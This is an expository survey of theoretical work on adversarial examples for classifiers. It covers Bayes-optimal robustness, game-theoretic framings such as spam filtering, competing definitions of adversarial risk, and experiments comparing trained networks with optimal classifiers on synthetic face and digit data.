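# Game-theoretic and Bayes-optimal accounts of adversarial examples

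## Adversarial examples and the two framings: optimal decisions and games

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is any rule that assigns a class to an input, such as "panda" or "wombat" to a photograph, or "spam" or "legitimate" to an email. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives the usual example, in which a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but outputs "wombat" after someone adds noise too faint for a human to notice.

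Nobody has settled why such inputs exist. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) called the reason unknown and listed some possible explanations: adversarial examples may be inevitable in certain high-dimensional problems, neural networks may behave too much like linear functions, or the data may contain features that predict the class well but are easily disrupted by small changes to the input. Two theoretical accounts do not depend on the details of particular networks. One describes what the best possible classifier would do if the distribution of the data were known. The other treats the attacker and the classifier as opponents in a game.

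### Budgets, norms and risks

An input is a vector x of d numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses of an image. With two classes, the label y is −1 or +1, and pairs (x, y) come from a data distribution P. The input does not always determine the label. For example, a badly written digit might be a 4 in 70% of cases and a 9 in the rest. The attacker adds a change δ to x, whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Most work measures this size with either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, or the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

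A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1. Changing them all by the full amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2.8 could instead turn seven pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged, which looks quite different.

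Suppose the classifier is linear, so it outputs the sign of a weighted sum w·x. Say every weight is +0.05 or −0.05, the sum for our image is 2, and no pixel is close to pure black or white. The attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.06 and brightens each of the others by 0.06. Each change lowers the sum by 0.003, so all 784 together lower it by 2.35, to −0.35, and the class flips. Random noise of the same size per pixel would typically move the sum by less than 0.1, because most of the contributions cancel. Petersen and Zech show more generally that a suitable change of 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁ per pixel always reverses the sign of the sum, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. ‖w‖₁ tends to be large when there are many pixels, so the change can be small.

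Two probabilities measure how well a classifier f does. Standard risk is the chance of an error on an unaltered input, and adversarial risk is the chance that some change within the budget produces one:

$$R(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f(x)\neq y\big],\qquad R_\varepsilon(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\exists\,\delta:\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\ f(x+\delta)\neq y\big].$$

The attacker may always leave the input alone, so adversarial risk is never below standard risk.

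The Bayes classifier predicts the more probable class at each point, which gives it the lowest possible standard risk. If class +1 has probability η(x) at x, the classifier errs there with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The average of this probability over the data distribution is the Bayes error, and neither more data nor a bigger model can reduce the standard risk below it.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. Inputs are uniformly distributed over two squares of side 2 in the plane, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The label is +1 with probability 0.7 in the right-hand square and −1 with probability 0.7 in the left-hand square. The sign of the horizontal coordinate is a Bayes classifier, with an error of 0.3. Both squares are at distance 1 from its decision boundary, so an ℓ∞ attacker with ε below 1 cannot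 change any prediction, and the adversarial risk is also 0.3. At ε = 1.5 the attacker can move a quarter of the points across the boundary. The classifier labelled 70% of these correctly before the attack, so the adversarial risk rises to 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.475. At ε = 2 the adversarial risk is 0.65, higher than the 0.5 of a classifier that always answers +1.

So when an attacker is present, the most accurate rule can do worse than one that looks useless. An adversarial Bayes classifier is a rule with the lowest adversarial risk for a given distribution and budget, and its risk is called the optimal adversarial risk.

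### Three meanings of a successful attack

The formula for adversarial risk compares the prediction f(x′) at the perturbed input x′ with the label of the original input x. Not all papers do this, and the difference matters more than one would expect. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by what f(x′) has to differ from. Below, c(x) is the true class of x, and we assume for now that each input has exactly one.

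- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The output flips, whether or not it was right before.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The output differs from the original input's class.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The output is wrong about the perturbed input's own class.

A one-dimensional example shows how they differ. Suppose the true class is +1 above 0 and −1 below, the classifier's boundary is at 0.3, and the perturbation budget is 0.5.

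| Original x | Perturbed x′ | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | no | yes | no |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | yes | no | no |

The second row is troublesome because the attack succeeds under two of the three definitions, even though the attacker has pushed the input over the true boundary and the classifier correctly reports the new class. The last row is stranger, since the attacker has corrected the classifier's mistake and this is a successful attack under the prediction-change definition.

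The difference is clearer for a perfect classifier. Suppose the classifier's boundary is at 0, matching the true boundary, and the inputs are spread uniformly between −1 and 1. Its error-region risk is zero at every budget, since there is no error region to push an input into. Its prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks at ε = 0.5 are both 50%, because half of the inputs lie within 0.5 of the boundary.

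Diochnos and colleagues name two conditions under which the prediction-change and error-region definitions agree: the classifier is right about the original inputs, and the true class does not change within the budget. Both seem reasonable for faint noise on clear photographs, but neither holds in general, and the two definitions can then give very different results. The paper also studies classifiers on strings of bits that output 1 exactly when certain chosen bits are all 1. Suppose the learned rule requires twenty bits and the true rule requires only two of those twenty. An attacker must change about ten bits on average to flip the learned rule's output, so the rule looks robust under the prediction-change definition. But three changes are always enough to reach an input on which the learned rule is wrong, because switching on the two bits the true rule requires makes the true answer 1,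 while the learned rule nearly always still returns 0.

That is a good argument for the error-region definition, which the same paper recommends as the default. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that we can rarely measure error under this definition, because nobody has labels for the perturbed inputs. The corrupted-instance definition needs only the labels that come with the data. The formula for R_ε above uses this second definition, and so assumes that the budget is too small to change the true class.

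### Suggala's redefinition of adversarial risk

Suggala and colleagues argue that this assumption had misled several papers into concluding that accuracy and robustness must conflict. If two inputs with true labels +1 and −1 are closer together than ε, a classifier that labels both correctly must give them different outputs, so under the usual definition it counts as fragile at both. They attribute the conflict to this definition, which penalizes the classifier for correct changes of label.

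Their remedy is a base classifier g, a reference that decides what the true class is; in vision tasks it would be a human. A change δ is adversarial for f only if f agrees with g at x, g gives the same class at x and x + δ, and f departs from that class at x + δ. In a formula, with ℓ equal to 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, the new risk is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\ g(x+\delta)=g(x)}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),g(x)\big)-\ell\big(f(x),g(x)\big)\Big].$$

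The subtraction removes errors that f makes even without an attacker, which leaves only the first of the five rows in the table above.

Their first theorem then shows that if g is a Bayes classifier, any rule that minimises standard risk plus any non-negative multiple of the new adversarial risk is also a Bayes classifier, so there is no trade-off between the two risks. This follows mostly from the definition of the new risk. The attacker may only use changes across which g stays constant, so g's adversarial risk is exactly zero.

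Their result for the old definition is more informative. The same conclusion holds under a margin condition, which requires that, with probability one, the Bayes classifier assigns the same class to a random input and every point within ε of it. If no Bayes classifier meets this condition and the adversarial term has enough weight, the minimisers are no longer Bayes classifiers and standard accuracy can fall. They checked this on the two squares by fitting linear classifiers to 100,000 samples. Standard risk stayed at 0.3 for budgets up to 1, but for larger budgets it could rise when the adversarial term had a large weight.

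Whether real images satisfy the margin condition is an empirical question. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies by Sharif and co-workers suggesting that CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, does not satisfy it at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. That budget is larger than experiments normally allow, and Suggala and colleagues left the question open for the usual budgets.

Using a Bayes classifier in place of the human also creates a problem. Petersen and Zech use a similar three-part definition, but they insist that the reference is not just a minimiser of standard risk. A photograph of a panda with added noise may lie where the data distribution puts no probability. The distribution then doesn't determine which class is more probable, even though a human still recognises the panda.

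### The attacker as an opponent

A game describes what each side can choose and what each combination of choices is worth to each side. In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain. Suppose a mail provider can filter mail by its wording or by its links, and a spammer can disguise either one. The entries below are invented shares of spam that get through, which the spammer wants high and the provider wants low.

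| | Spammer disguises wording | Spammer disguises links |
|---|---|---|
| Wording filter | 50% | 10% |
| Link filter | 20% | 40% |

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a fixed strategy of the other player. The spammer's best response to the wording filter is to disguise the wording. The provider should then switch to the link filter, the spammer should disguise the links, and the provider should go back to the wording filter, so no pair of fixed choices (pure strategies) is stable.

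The players can reach a stable outcome by choosing at random (using mixed strategies). If the provider draws a filter at random for each message, the wording filter with probability 1/3, then 30% of the spam gets through whichever disguise the spammer picks. If the spammer tosses a fair coin to pick the disguise, 30% gets through whichever filter the provider runs. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Without randomness, the result depends heavily on who commits first. The provider can hold the figure to 40% at best if it must reveal its filter in advance, and to 20% if the spammer must reveal the disguise in advance.

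Adversarial risk fits this description. The designer picks a classifier, the attacker picks a change for each input, and the payoff is the probability of an error. R_ε(f) is the highest error probability the attacker can cause when it knows f and moves second, so minimizing adversarial risk solves the game for one order of play. Adversarial training, which fits a model to inputs perturbed to raise its current loss, aims at the same minimum of a maximum. The game framing also covers randomized choices and the opposite order, in which the attacker moves first.

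The game framing also predates concern about adversarial attacks on neural networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a cost-sensitive classifier and a cost-sensitive adversary. The game is not zero-sum, and it puts a price on each change to a message instead of giving the adversary a fixed budget. In the paper's experiments, the spammer gains 20 units of utility for each spam message that gets through and, in the simplest scenario, loses 1 for each word added. The filter's owner gains 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for each missed spam message and loses at least 10 for each legitimate message blocked.

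They started from naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time, which adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. The spammer's best response is to add the words most typical of legitimate mail until the total drops below the threshold, provided this costs less than 20. The owner's best response to that is to estimate, for each incoming message, the probability that the spammer disguised another message as this one.

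On a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, with a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. After the spammer added words, naive Bayes missed all 481. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, while naive Bayes had blocked two.

The recovery from 481 to 93 is impressive, but the aware filter faced exactly the attack its designers had modelled, and that attack assumed a naive Bayes filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected to another assumption, that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it.

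When Dalvi and colleagues let the filter and the spammer keep responding to each other in the word-adding scenario, the two did not settle down, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values. Words that the spammer took from legitimate mail became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. They then stopped being signs of spam, and the spammer used them again. This is the same cycle as in the two-by-two table. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists for a restricted version of the game, in which each alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, and leaves the general case open.

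### Three possible sources of vulnerability

If a trained classifier fails under attack, the fault could lie in the problem or in the training, and the theory separates three possibilities.

The boundary of the Bayes classifier may run close to the data. The most accurate rule is then easy to fool, as with the two squares once ε exceeds 1, and making a model robust may reduce its accuracy. Better training for accuracy would not help, because it would only bring the model closer to this easily fooled rule.

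It may also be that every classifier, including the adversarial Bayes classifier, must err under attack. Diochnos and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for inputs uniform over strings of n bits and any classifier that starts with a small error. They state that such results cover particular distributions, which do not include the ones that generate images or voices. Human vision makes it harder to extend the claim to photographs, since people seem to classify them both accurately and robustly.

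Alternatively, a robust and accurate classifier exists, but training doesn't find it. Petersen and Zech show how this can happen even when the trained classifier makes no mistakes on the data. In a simplified version of their construction, all inputs lie on a horizontal line through the origin, and their class depends on which side of the origin they are on. The sign of 0.1x₁ + x₂ classifies all of them correctly, but moving the point (1, 0) down by 0.11 flips the output, even though the point is still far to the right of the origin. Nothing in the data favours a vertical boundary, which would be just as accurate and much harder to fool.

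Suggala and colleagues prove that ordinary training can end up in this position. In their model, the data vary in only k of d coordinates and are zero in the rest. Gradient descent starts from random weights and never changes those on the unused coordinates, since they have no effect on any training example. It arrives at a Bayes classifier whose adversarial risk is at least 95%, even under the new, more lenient definition. The ℓ∞ budget the attacker needs for this shrinks in proportion to 1/√(d − k).

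## When the most accurate classifier is itself easy to fool

The Bayes classifier for the two squares withstood every attack with a budget below 1 and did worse than always giving the same answer at a budget of 2. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) analyze when the Bayes classifier is robust for a broader family of distributions. They take two equally common classes with known densities p₁ and p₂, so the Bayes classifier picks the class whose density is higher at x. They use the prediction-change definition of an attack and measure attack size in the ℓ2 norm. The classifier's robustness depends on how thin each class is in its thinnest direction, and hardly at all on the number of dimensions.

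### Two classes of the same thickness

The simplest case is two round Gaussian clouds with the same standard deviation σ in every direction and means a distance D apart. The paper's first theorem shows that when σ is much smaller than D, the Bayes classifier withstands every change shorter than D/2 for almost all points.

The proof reduces the problem to one dimension. The two densities differ only along the line that joins the means, so the classifier projects x onto this line and picks the nearer mean. The boundary is the plane halfway between the means, and the other directions don't affect the classification, however many there are.

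With σ = 1 and D = 10, the boundary lies 5 away from each mean and the Bayes error is below one in a million. About half the points lie slightly closer to the boundary than their mean does, so the distance D/2 is exact only in the limit of small σ, but 98% of points are still more than 3 away. These distances and the Bayes error are the same in the 49,152 dimensions of a small colour photograph. A typical point there is about 222 (√49,152) from its mean, but nearly all of that distance runs parallel to the boundary. Arguments from concentration of measure, by contrast, link vulnerability to high dimension.

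A classifier that is robust in this sense can still be fooled by a change too small to see. The theorem guarantees that the attacker must cover half the real difference between the classes, but whether a person can see that much depends on the classes. If the difference between the means is spread evenly over all 49,152 coordinates, changing each coordinate by 0.023 moves a mean to the boundary, and nobody would notice that against noise with a standard deviation of 1. In Richardson and Weiss's illustration, the two means are photographs of different faces, and the change is easy to see.

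Photographs of faces don't form a round cloud, of course. A common assumption is that they lie near a curved surface of low dimension in the space of all possible images. Richardson and Weiss approximate such a surface by many flat patches, each of which generates points as

$$x=\mu+Az+\eta.$$

Here μ is the centre of the patch, z is a short vector of standard normal variables, A maps z to a displacement along the patch, and η is small noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. Each class is a mixture of such patches, a model called a mixture of factor analysers.

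Their second theorem requires every patch in both classes to have the same σ, and every A to stretch z by the same amounts. Extending each patch gives a full flat subspace, and D is the shortest distance between a subspace of one class and one of the other. D is normally positive because two low-dimensional subspaces almost never meet in high dimensions. As σ shrinks to zero, almost all points keep the same classification under every change shorter than D/2.

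For small σ, the logarithm of a patch's density at x is roughly −r²/(2σ²), where r is the distance from x to the subspace, plus terms that are the same for both classes or too small to matter. The Bayes classifier therefore picks the class with the nearest subspace. A point from class 1 lies almost on its own subspace and at least D from any subspace of class 2. A change δ alters each distance by at most ‖δ‖, so a class 2 subspace cannot become the nearest until ‖δ‖ reaches D/2.

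For mixtures, the proof also assumes that each point clearly belongs to one patch within each class and that an attack does not move it to another. This is a strong assumption about the attacker, and it looks unnecessary here because the distance to the nearest of several subspaces also changes by at most ‖δ‖.

### One thin class and one wide class

The argument above depends on both classes having the same σ. Suppose instead that both classes are Gaussians on a line with mean 0, and that the standard deviation is 0.01 for the narrow class and 1 for the wide one. At 0 the narrow class has a hundred times the density of the wide class, but its density falls off very fast. The two are equal where

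$$100\,e^{-t^2/(2\cdot 0.01^2)}=e^{-t^2/2},$$

which gives t ≈ ±0.030. The Bayes classifier answers "narrow" between these two points and "wide" outside them. It gets 0.24% of the narrow class and 2.4% of the wide class wrong, so the Bayes error is about 1.3%.

Every point in the narrow class that the classifier gets right lies within about 0.030 of the boundary, so an attacker with ε = 0.031 can make the classifier misclassify them all. The median point in the wide class is 0.64 from the boundary, and the classifier gets only 5% of that class wrong under attack. The adversarial risk is the average over the two classes, about 52%.

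Moving the boundary out to ±0.061 raises the standard risk to 2.4% but lowers the adversarial risk at the same budget to 3.8%. Compared with this rule, the most accurate rule is one percentage point more accurate but loses nearly all the robustness.

The effect gets stronger as the narrow class gets thinner:

| Standard deviation of narrow class | Boundary | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.216 | 10.1% |
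| 0.01 | ±0.030 | 1.3% |
| 0.001 | ±0.0037 | 0.16% |

So the Bayes classifier becomes more accurate and easier to fool at the same time. Moving the classes apart helps surprisingly little. If the mean of the wide class is 10 instead of 0, the Bayes classifier makes almost no mistakes, but its boundary is still only about 0.10 from the mean of the narrow class. If both classes had a standard deviation of 0.01, the boundary would be 5 away.

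Richardson and Weiss prove the general version for Gaussians in any number of dimensions. Almost every point of class 1 comes arbitrarily close to the boundary as the standard deviation of class 1 in its least variable direction shrinks to zero, provided class 2 keeps some fixed variation in every direction. Within class 1, the coordinate t along this direction is independent of the other coordinates. If we hold the others fixed, the boundary is the solution of a quadratic equation in t, and its solutions approach the class 1 mean, so the attacker only has to move the point a tiny distance along t.

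Whether the most accurate classifier is easy to fool depends on a large difference between the smallest variances of the two classes, so it is not enough for the classes to be thin in different directions. Suppose class 1 has a standard deviation of 0.01 horizontally and 1 vertically, and class 2 has the reverse. Their smallest variances are equal. The boundary runs along the two diagonals, and only about 3% of points lie within 0.03 of it.

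The effect does not require Gaussians either. An appendix to the paper covers features with a finite number of possible values. Suppose every photograph in class 1 has a corner pixel of exactly 0, while every combination of pixel values can occur in class 2. Changing the corner pixel from 0 to 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 then rules out class 1, so the Bayes classifier switches its answer to class 2.

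One could object that this doesn't fool the classifier. Under the given distribution, a photograph with a corner pixel of 1 does belong to class 2, so the classifier is still right by the error-region definition. Petersen and Zech reach the same conclusion more generally. They say that a distribution exhausts the domain if every possible input either can occur in the data or is nonsense to a human. By their definition of an adversarial example, a Bayes classifier for such a distribution has none. The narrow and wide Gaussians exhaust the domain because any point on the line can occur.

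The two verdicts depend on different meanings of the label. The Bayes classifier is right if the label describes what usually occurs at the perturbed point. For security, though, the label normally needs to describe what the attacker started from, such as a photograph of a man's face, and by that standard the classifier has made a mistake that no human would make.

### Making both classes fragile

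With the narrow and wide Gaussians, half the data is mostly safe from adversarial perturbations. Richardson and Weiss's third theorem extends the result to mixtures in which each component of one class is extremely thin compared with some component of the other. Almost every point of either class is then close to the boundary.

A small amount of wide data is enough to make the most accurate classifier easy to fool. Suppose class A is 99% narrow data around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 1% wide data around 10, with a standard deviation of 1. Class B has its narrow 99% around 10 and its wide 1% around 0. The two narrow clusters are far apart, and the Bayes error is about 0.04%. But the boundary lies 0.043 on either side of each narrow cluster's center, so an attacker with a budget of 0.043 can change the classification of 99% of the data in both classes. The wide 1% moves the boundary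 this close only because there is no other data around the clusters.

Points from the widest component remain mostly safe because the other class has nothing wider, so "almost any point" holds only if such components have little weight. The location of the wide data also matters. If class A had a heavier wide component of its own around 0, a point pushed out of the narrow cluster there would still belong to class A. The proof excludes this case by again assuming that an attack does not move a point to another component of its own class, and this time the assumption is needed. Richardson and Weiss did build synthetic face datasets with one wide component per class, on which imperceptible changes fool the optimal classifier.

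### Where there are no data

Gaussian densities are positive everywhere, so the Bayes classifier in these examples is unique apart from ties. If σ in the second theorem is exactly zero, however, the data lie only on the flat patches, and any rule that labels the patches correctly is a Bayes classifier, whatever it does in between. Faint noise makes the Bayes classifier unique again. It picks the nearest subspace if the noise is equally strong in both classes, but if the noise is unequal, its boundary lies close to the class with less noise.

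This matters more in theory than in training. With σ = 0.01 and subspaces 10 apart, the boundary lies 500 standard deviations from the data. No training set will contain a point there, so, as in the noiseless case, the data don't determine how the classifier behaves in the gap.

Suggala and colleagues show that when the Bayes classifier is unique, minimising standard risk also minimises adversarial risk as they define it, if the learner has unlimited data and can choose any classifier. Adversarial training then adds nothing. Their result on gradient descent and unused coordinates covers the case where the Bayes classifier is not unique, for linear classifiers and two Gaussian classes.

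For example, suppose each input has one useful coordinate, x₁, and 10,000 unused coordinates that are always zero. The useful coordinate has a mean of 3 or −3, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The theorem prescribes random initial weights, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for this number of coordinates. Training with the logistic loss brings the weight on x₁ to 6 and leaves the others at their initial values. The trained classifier is Bayes-optimal, with an error of 0.13%. A typical input of class +1 has x₁ = 3 and a score of 18.

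The attacker changes each unused coordinate by 0.04, always against the sign of its weight. These weights average 0.08 in absolute size, so the score falls by 0.04 × 0.08 × 10,000 = 32, and about 99% of predictions flip even though x₁ has not changed. Setting these weights to zero leaves the standard risk exactly the same, but the attacker would then have to change x₁ by about 3 to flip a prediction.

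Suggala and colleagues conclude that standard training is insufficient and that adversarial training is needed. The linear example supports only the first claim. Starting the weights at zero would also solve the problem, and so would a small penalty on large weights, because fitting the data does not require the unused weights to be nonzero. The equivalent for a deep network is less clear.

Another of their theorems shows that even when the Bayes classifier is unique, a classifier with nearly the same error can be easy to fool. Suppose the 10,000 coordinates are no longer constant but contain noise with a standard deviation of 1, which carries no information about the class. The Bayes classifier is now unique and uses only x₁. A linear classifier with a weight of 3 on x₁ and weights of ±0.01 on the rest has an error of 0.22%, against a Bayes error of 0.13%, but an ℓ∞ budget of 0.18 is enough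 to flip more than 99% of its predictions. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a classifier, only that coming within a tenth of a percentage point of the Bayes error guarantees very little robustness.

### Models that can answer "don't know"

If many classifiers fit the data equally well, one could average their predictions and treat disagreement as a warning. This works in the example with constant unused coordinates if we average over all possible draws of the unused weights instead of keeping one. An attack of 0.04 per coordinate, tailored to one set of weights, typically moves the score under another set by only about 0.4, compared with a score of 18. As long as the attacker leaves x₁ alone, the average never favours the wrong class, though its confidence falls below 90% once the changes reach about 1.4 per coordinate.

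Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove a theorem along these lines for Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, given the training data, and averages its predictions over that distribution. "Bayesian" refers to this averaging, so a Bayesian neural network need not be a Bayes classifier.

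They define adversarial examples differently, using a confidence threshold that we can set at 90%. An input is adversarial if it lies far from the training data but the model is still confident about it, or if a small change switches the model from confidently predicting one class to confidently predicting another. Answers below the threshold do not count as failures.

To measure disagreement, they take the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions:

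$$I=H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(p_\omega)\big].$$

Here p_ω is the probability that the network with weights ω gives to class 1, p̄ is the average of these probabilities, and H is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for a 50:50 one. If half the networks give probability 1 to one class and half give probability 1 to the other, I is 1 bit. If every network gives 50:50, the average is still 50:50 but I is 0, because the networks all treat the input as equally ambiguous.

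The theorem requires two properties. First, the model assigns probability 1 to every training label and gives the same output for inputs that are equivalent under the data distribution, such as an image and a shifted copy of it. Second, I is above H(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits everywhere except in small balls around the training points and their transformed copies. The balls exist because the model's output is continuous, so if it assigns probability 1 to a label at some point, it still assigns that label at least 90% probability some distance around the point.

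The proof has two cases. Inside a ball, the model confidently gives the label of the training point at the centre. Outside the balls, H(p̄) is at least I and therefore above 0.47 bits, so p̄ lies between 10% and 90% and the model is not confident.

This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the second property more or less means that the model is confident only where it should be. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved that such a network exists. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the balls, so a tiny change could be enough to turn a confident answer into "don't know". If the system must output a class anyway, it may output the wrong one. That error would count towards adversarial risk as defined earlier, so the theorem does not bound that risk. Two balls with different labels could also lie very close together, and a small step from one to the other fits the second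 part of Gal and Smith's definition. The proof excludes this case only by treating both answers as correct.

The requirement of certainty is hard to reconcile with overlapping classes. The proof assumes that no training input has both labels, and a random sample from the narrow and wide Gaussians would satisfy this assumption. But 2.4% of the wide points fall where the narrow class is more probable, and the model would have to be certain about each of them. Gal and Smith say the proof can be adapted to ambiguous data by using I instead of the entropy.

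The requirement to treat similar inputs alike rules out a trivial solution, a model that answers "don't know" to everything except exact copies of its training data. Such a model has no adversarial examples, but it is useless. Gal and Smith illustrate the requirement with a dataset by Gilmer and co-workers, in which the two classes are concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. An ordinary network trained on 50 million points still had adversarial examples on the spheres, whereas a model that treats all rotations of an input alike needs only one training point per sphere. Nobody can list all the relevant transformations for photographs. Gal and Smith cite accuracy above 99% on test images of handwritten digits as evidence that networks learn enough of them. That accuracy is reasonable evidence that the model accepts ordinary digits, but it is little evidence of how the model handles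 perturbed ones.

They tested the requirement that disagreement rises away from the data on artificial digit images with a known density. To average over networks they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that is accurate but too slow for large models. Disagreement was indeed higher where the density was low. They then attacked the Bayesian model and an ordinary network, and compared the share of labels that changed with the share that changed under random noise of the same size:

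| Model | ε | Changed by attack | Changed by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.1 | 52% | 3% |
| Bayesian network | 0.1 | 14% | 10% |
| Ordinary network | 0.2 | 97% | 3% |
| Bayesian network | 0.2 | 32% | 23% |

The attack did little better than noise against the Bayesian network. After the attack, the two networks' predictions had about the same uncertainty at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.2 only the ordinary network's predictions had almost none. But noise alone changed the Bayesian network's answer far more often than the ordinary network's, and the Bayesian network still got about a third of the attacked images wrong at ε = 0.2. The attack also calculated each gradient on a single freshly sampled network, and averaging the gradient over many networks at each step would be a harder test.

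Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, approximates the average with less computation but fails the requirement more clearly. Gal and Smith found "holes" far from the training digits where the dropout model was confident, and they searched these holes for meaningless images. The model gave 76% of the resulting images a confidence above 90%, though they tried only 15. Combining several dropout models closed some of the holes. On photographs of cats and dogs, combining five models raised the score for detecting attacked images from 0.63 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

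## Experiments on data whose optimal classifier is known

If a network trained on photographs is easy to fool, the Bayes classifier for those photographs may be just as fragile, or the training may have gone wrong. Nobody can check this directly, because the density of real photographs is unknown. Richardson and Weiss avoided this problem by fitting a model to real photographs and training classifiers on new images sampled from it. They knew the exact density of the samples, so they could compute the Bayes classifier and attack it alongside the trained ones.

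### Sampled faces and digits

The model is the mixture of flat patches from the theorems above. Richardson and Weiss split CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, by an attribute such as smiling or wearing glasses, and fitted one mixture to each half. Each patch has ten directions of variation, and each class has one patch per thousand photographs. They fitted mixtures for twelve attributes and for three pairs of handwritten digits (0 and 6, 2 and 7, 4 and 5). Other generative models produce sharper pictures, but the Bayes classifier requires only the density of an image under each class's model, which is easy to calculate for a mixture of Gaussians.

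Every dataset has two versions. In the symmetric version, the noise around the patches has a standard deviation of 0.01 everywhere, which is close to the conditions under which the Bayes classifier is provably robust. In the asymmetric version, each class also has one very wide component, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The attacker can change an image by any amount, and the score is the mean ℓ2 length of the changes that flip a correct prediction. For the faces, the altered images look almost identical to the originals when the mean is below 1.5, and the changes are obvious when it is around 3.

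The optimal classifier scores 3.3 on the symmetric version of the male/female data and 0.9 on the asymmetric one. For the digits 0 and 6, the scores are 3.0 and 0.5. The theory predicts the symmetric scores quite well. A male or female face is on average 6.2 from the nearest patch of the other class, and the boundary should lie halfway, at 3.1.

### What the trained classifiers learned

The symmetric data certainly has a robust and almost perfectly accurate classifier. Richardson and Weiss trained three kinds of classifier to see which would learn it. The first was a convolutional network, the standard neural network for images, which passes small learned filters over the picture.

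The second was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that tries to leave the widest possible gap between its boundary and the training examples. The third was an RBF SVM, which can draw a curved boundary. It centres a bump on each of a selection of training images xᵢ and outputs the sign of

$$b+\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2},$$

where b and the αᵢ ≥ 0 are learned, and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Training images close to x therefore dominate the result. If the bumps are very wide, the RBF SVM behaves much like a linear one.

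These are the mean lengths of successful attacks for some of the symmetric datasets:

| Dataset | Optimal | Network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On all fifteen datasets, the network classified at least 98% of unaltered images correctly but was easier to fool than the optimal classifier. For the faces in the table, fooling the network took only about a quarter of the change needed to fool the optimal classifier. The difference was much smaller for the digits. The linear SVM did worst, even though it is trained to maximize the margin, because the optimal boundary is curved and a flat boundary cannot match it.

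A change of length 0.8 fools the optimal classifier on the asymmetric version of the "smiling" data, and a change of length 0.86 fools the network on the symmetric version. So the length of a successful attack isn't enough to tell whether the vulnerability comes from the data or the training.

Richardson and Weiss made the network wider and deeper and trained it for longer, on up to a million images sampled afresh during training, but none of this made it noticeably more robust. The extra images probably didn't help because none of them falls in the gap between the classes, as in the earlier example of subspaces 10 apart.

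They also tried TRADES, an adversarial training method that won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. It penalizes outputs that change under attack, and the penalty's weight, β, sets how much accuracy is traded for robustness. Only one of the settings they tried produced a robust network, and that network was much less accurate than either the optimal classifier or the RBF SVM. The symmetric data do not force this trade-off, so a loss of accuracy under adversarial training is weak evidence that accuracy and robustness conflict in the data themselves.

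In the simplest case, each class consisted of noisy copies of a single photograph, as in the earlier illustration with two faces. Even then, the network learned a classifier that small changes could fool.

### Was the failure avoidable?

Richardson and Weiss conclude that in many realistic settings vulnerability results from suboptimal training and is not an unavoidable property of learning in high dimensions. The evidence supports part of this conclusion well, namely that the networks missed a robust classifier that existed. A small change that flips a network's prediction proves that its decision boundary is close, whichever attack found the change, and both a theorem and measured distances between patches support the robustness of the optimal classifier.

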